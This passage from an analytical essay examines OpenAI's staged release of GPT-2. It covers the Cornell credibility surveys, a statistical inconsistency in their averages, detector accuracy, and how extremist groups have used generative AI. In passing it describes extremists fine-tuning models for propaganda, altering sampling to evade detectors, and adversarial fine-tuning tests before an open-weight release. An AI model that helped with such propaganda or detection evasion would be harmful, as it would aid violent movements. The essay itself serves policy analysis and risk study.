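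CREST describes this work as filling a gap, since the potential of fine-tuning to produce credible extremist text had "remained unevaluated". CTEC had fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies in 2019, so this is right only in the narrow sense that CTEC had never measured credibility with readers. The guide discusses only the 2020 study by McGuffie and Newhouse, which it mistakenly describes as a test of GPT-2 rather than GPT-3. The 2019 study seems to have been overlooked more generally, as Baele also credits the 2020 paper with the first demonstration that a large language model could easily generate extremist content.

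### How extremists have used AI

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist activity online, examined 5,000 AI-generated items from extremist spaces and judged that people were mainly using AI to speed up and add to their own work. Islamic State supporters fit this description. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), trace the supporters' experiments with AI back to about 2023, when they began making propaganda images. The supporters later added chants, translations and video news bulletins. After a bulletin about the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, they argued over whether their religion permitted the technology. In later videos they blurred the artificial newscaster's face.

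In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted the statement as a mistake. Much of its advice was banal, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. Detection software classified one passage urging readers to adopt AI as entirely AI-written.

Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda had increased the Islamic State's audience, brought in more recruits or led to violence. They are more concerned about supporters who ask chatbots for help planning attacks, and about models that people can run on their own computers, where no company can monitor the questions.

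Researchers disagree about how much AI-generated propaganda matters. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, call generative AI a "force multiplier" and point to the Islamic State's AI-made news videos and fake audio, which appear in several languages within days of a major event. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, think the risks are often overstated. They accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper and faster to produce, but argue that radicalization depends heavily on personal and social circumstances, and that propaganda must compete for readers' limited attention with the extra material everyone else can now produce. Jihadists' followers also value religious authority and may not accept it from a machine.

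The sceptics have the better evidence on propaganda so far. Cosgrove and colleagues' examples show that terrorists can publish more, but don't show that more people join them as a result. Experiments in which AI changes people's opinions on policy don't settle whether it helps recruitment either, because supporting lower tuition fees for immigrants is very different from joining a violent movement.

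But researchers can easily miss the use that CTEC imagined. A machine-written comment may look like any other, whereas an AI-made newscaster is easy to spot. Broekaert and Clarke note that supporters often don't disclose their use of chatbots for translation. They also point out that even a handful of extra supporters could have lethal consequences. An increase that small would barely show up in figures on audience or recruitment.

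## The comparison of model sizes and the release decisions

### August 2019

When OpenAI released the 774M model in August 2019, it cited Cornell's early finding that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the New York Times. OpenAI wrote that this and similar research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". But the 72% came from readers of stories written by the 355M model, which had been public since May. The figure was a reason to worry about language models in general, but it didn't measure how much more convincing the 774M model was.

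Cornell also tested hand-picked stories from the 774M model, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had the results before it released the model. The *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article gives two dates for that survey, 10 August and 9 September, the second of which falls after the release. The earlier date is more likely, because Solaiman and colleagues mention that a previous version of their report described the 774M model as sometimes outperforming the 1.5B model, and they published the first version when the 774M model was released.

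OpenAI planned to release the 1.5B model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this. It didn't say how serious a finding would have to be to change the plan. The only numerical standard in the August post was for detectors, which OpenAI thought would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, but it didn't make this a condition for release. In November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

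### The third Cornell experiment

Kreps and McCain's third experiment came closest to measuring the added risk of a larger model. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models, all continuing the first sentence of the Times article about the North Korean ship. A short program then removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last sentences but didn't reject any story for poor quality, so the comparison was fairer than one between hand-picked stories.

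The researchers surveyed 203 people about the 355M model and 199 about the 774M model on 16 October 2019, and 207 about the 1.5B model the next day. They planned for each person to read a different story, so the survey covered about 200 stories per model instead of the three or four in the first experiment. OpenAI released the 1.5B model less than three weeks after the survey.

Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings, giving a total from 3 to 12, and rescaled it to a credibility index from 1 to 10, which amounts to subtracting 2. For example, ratings of somewhat believable (3), not very accurate (2) and somewhat clear (3) give a total of 8 and an index of 6.

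In the November report, the average index was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M and 6.91 for the 1.5B. Even the 1.5B model's average corresponds to slightly less than "somewhat" on each question. It scored 0.19 points higher than the 774M, a difference that would result if about one reader in five raised one of their three ratings by one step.

Some readers noticed serious faults, including one who complained that a story from the 355M model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several called their story "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might have produced it. Others noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but still found the story credible because it was plausible. Solaiman and colleagues report that accuracy ratings varied more between the models than believability or clarity ratings did. So part of the larger models' advantage on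 the index came from higher accuracy ratings, even though many readers were willing to overlook inaccuracy.

### Two sets of averages

The journal version of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* gives a very different average for the 355M model:

| Source | 355M | 774M | 1.5B | Step from 355M to 774M | Step from 774M to 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues | 6.07 | 6.72 | 6.91 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
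| *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* | 6.65 | 6.72 | 6.93 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The last increase in model size brings a small gain in credibility that is almost the same in both sets of figures. In the November figures, the gain from the first increase is much larger, which looks like diminishing returns from size. In the journal's figures, that first gain is close to zero, so the pattern of diminishing returns nearly disappears.

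The appendix describes the experiment without mentioning the earlier figures. The figures may differ because the researchers added a fourth rating to the index, from their question about overall credibility. This would fit the journal article's higher figure for how consistently the ratings agree, above 0.85 compared with 0.80 to 0.84 in the appendix. But this explanation is hard to believe, because it would produce the new 355M average only if readers had rated that model's overall credibility at about 3.5 out of 4, compared with about 2.9 for the 774M, despite giving it lower ratings on the other three questions combined.

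Another result in the appendix suggests a problem with the 355M data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of readers at or below any given score. This gap is 5 percentage points between the 774M and 1.5B models but 61 points between the 355M and 774M models, which is far too large to be consistent with the journal's averages.

The arithmetic is short. If *F*(*k*) is the share of a group's readers whose score is *k* or lower, the difference between two averages on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 is the sum of nine gaps:

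$$\bar{x}_{774}-\bar{x}_{355}=\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left[F_{355}(k)-F_{774}(k)\right]$$

One of these gaps is 0.61, and the same test shows that none of the other eight is below −0.055. The averages must therefore differ by at least 0.61 − 8 × 0.055, or 0.17. The journal's averages differ by only 0.07, which is impossible if both groups' scores were on the same scale. The November difference of 0.65 is possible but very odd, since a shift of that size would normally produce a largest gap of about 0.13.

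The 61-point gap is therefore poor evidence for either version. Somebody may have coded or scaled the 355M answers differently in one of the analyses, but that is a guess. Kreps and colleagues put their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can recalculate the averages.

### How small the last step was

The November decision depended on the step from the 774M to the 1.5B model, so the disputed 355M average is a less serious problem than the small size of the survey. The appendix's reliability figures imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With about 200 readers per model, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 0.4. The 1.5B model's real lead could have been anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6, and the November report treated a step close to 0.6 as significant. Detecting a difference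 of 0.2 reliably would have taken about 1,600 readers per model.

Even the November figures did not firmly establish diminishing returns from larger models. The gain in credibility from the smallest model to the middle one was 0.46 points larger than the gain from the middle one to the largest, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.7 points. In the journal's figures, no two of the three models differ clearly.

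Solaiman and colleagues also conclude that the 1.5B model's advantage was mainly in its best stories. Nineteen readers gave a 1.5B story the top rating on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. If the 1.5B model does produce more top-rated stories, that would matter a great deal to a propagandist who generates many stories and picks the best. But a difference of five readers could easily be chance, and because only one reader rated each story, a perfect score may reflect an unusually generous reader rather than the quality of the story.

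The experiment had other limits. All the stories continued the same sentence about the same event, and the researchers surveyed people about one model at a time instead of assigning them to the three models at random. They also didn't include a human-written story for comparison.

A small difference between neighbouring model sizes is weak evidence about much larger models. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and Clark and colleagues' participants were worse at recognising its news stories than GPT-2's.

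### The November decision

In November, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the increase in credibility over the 774M model seemed low. It next listed CTEC's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 for propaganda, but did not explain how it weighed the two findings.

CTEC's finding was a weak argument against this release because it showed no added risk over the 774M model, which extremists could already fine-tune. If OpenAI had considered the possibility of misuse alone enough reason to withhold a model, it should have stopped at a smaller size.

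OpenAI had also seen little misuse. Its staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but mostly with little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to use GPT-2 for spam or phishing. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not as immediate as they had thought. They acknowledged that the monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

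Withholding the model would also have achieved less by then. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger language models since August. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. His decision shows that restraint could still have some effect, but a strategy that depends on every capable group holding back can easily fail.

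The last argument for release was that it would help people build detectors. OpenAI found that detectors trained on a large model's text also worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's text worked much less well on text from larger ones. Researchers who wanted to detect the 1.5B model's output therefore needed samples of it. OpenAI had already published many in May, but researchers who had the model itself could also fine-tune it and vary how it chose each word, as someone trying to avoid detection would.

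OpenAI released its own detector with the model. It built the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text well but is not designed to write it. The detector was about 95% accurate on a test set that was half human-written and half from the 1.5B GPT-2. Accuracy passed 90% once a text reached about 70 words, and depended heavily on the method used to sample words from GPT-2. If the error rate were the same for human and machine text, a platform with a million human posts would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them. At the 99.9% accuracy that OpenAI had mentioned in August, it would wrongly flag 1,000. OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector used alone, and noted that publishing the detector would help people learn to evade it.

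The detection research is also evidence that larger models carried more risk. When GPT-2 chose words without restrictions, one of OpenAI's simpler detectors was right 88% of the time on text from the 124M model but only 74% of the time on text from the 1.5B model. Readers' credibility ratings don't measure this risk, because two stories can be equally believable even if one is much harder for software to detect.

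One argument against release is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The evidence of little misuse also covered only a few months and came from smaller, less reliable models. In the November figures, the 1.5B model scored 0.84 points higher for credibility than the 355M model, the largest available to the public until August. OpenAI considered only the last 0.19 points of that difference because it had already released the intermediate-sized model.

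Without a threshold, the Cornell results are hard to treat as a real test, because it is unclear what result, if any, would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. When it released the 774M model in August, OpenAI said the credibility findings made it more cautious. When it released the 1.5B model in November, it said they made it more inclined to release. OpenAI also said it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, which was a reason that did not depend on the findings.

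The release decision was still reasonable, mainly because comparable models already existed and GPT-2 needed so much human help to be useful for propaganda. The small increase in credibility between model sizes also supported the decision, but it was too uncertain to be strong evidence for it.

### How independent the studies were

OpenAI had to approve publication, shared authorship of its report with both teams, and generated the stories for the third experiment itself. There is no sign that it hand-picked them, but in a fully independent test Cornell would have run the models.

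The journal article discloses that Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI and that early access to the model was given under a non-disclosure agreement. An earlier working paper, posted online, listed Brundage as "Independent". Kreps used personal research funds, which removed one obvious conflict of interest, though access to an unreleased model was itself valuable.

The revised averages appeared after OpenAI had decided on the November release, and they barely changed the difference between the 774M and 1.5B models, so they are not evidence that OpenAI shaped the results to justify that release. But they do make the earlier release of the 774M model look less risky, which is another reason for someone outside the team to recalculate them.

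### Later accounts of the GPT-2 release

MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some AI researchers considered OpenAI's caution smart and others considered it a publicity stunt. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 decision at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) adds in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20 by then.

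After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models through an online service, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". This finding supports studying real use as well as running experiments before release. The operator of an online service can also cut off abusive users, which is impossible with a downloaded model.

In March 2025, OpenAI revisited its handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning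 from how people use them.

OpenAI seems to have softened this passage after publishing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, objected to OpenAI's retelling. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was itself an early example of iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people acted on a concern.

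The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive. GPT-2 might have immediately helped with every misuse that OpenAI listed in its February announcement. Brundage also correctly describes the release as incremental. Whether OpenAI was too cautious is a separate question. It overestimated how soon less skilled groups would misuse the model, but it learned this partly by delaying the full release and watching for misuse.

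Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little between releases. That was roughly true of GPT-2, whose last two versions differed in size by a factor of two. Trager doubted that it would hold for OpenAI's later systems.

### Fine-tuning tests before an open-weight release

In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights (its parameters) should examine how malicious people could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

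Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a well-resourced attacker could achieve. The fine-tuned model performed below o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. It added at most slightly to what was already possible in biology with other developers' open-weight models. OpenAI therefore had both a limit set in advance and a comparison with public models, neither of which CTEC's 2019 study had provided. But the tests did not measure whether the models could write more convincing propaganda.
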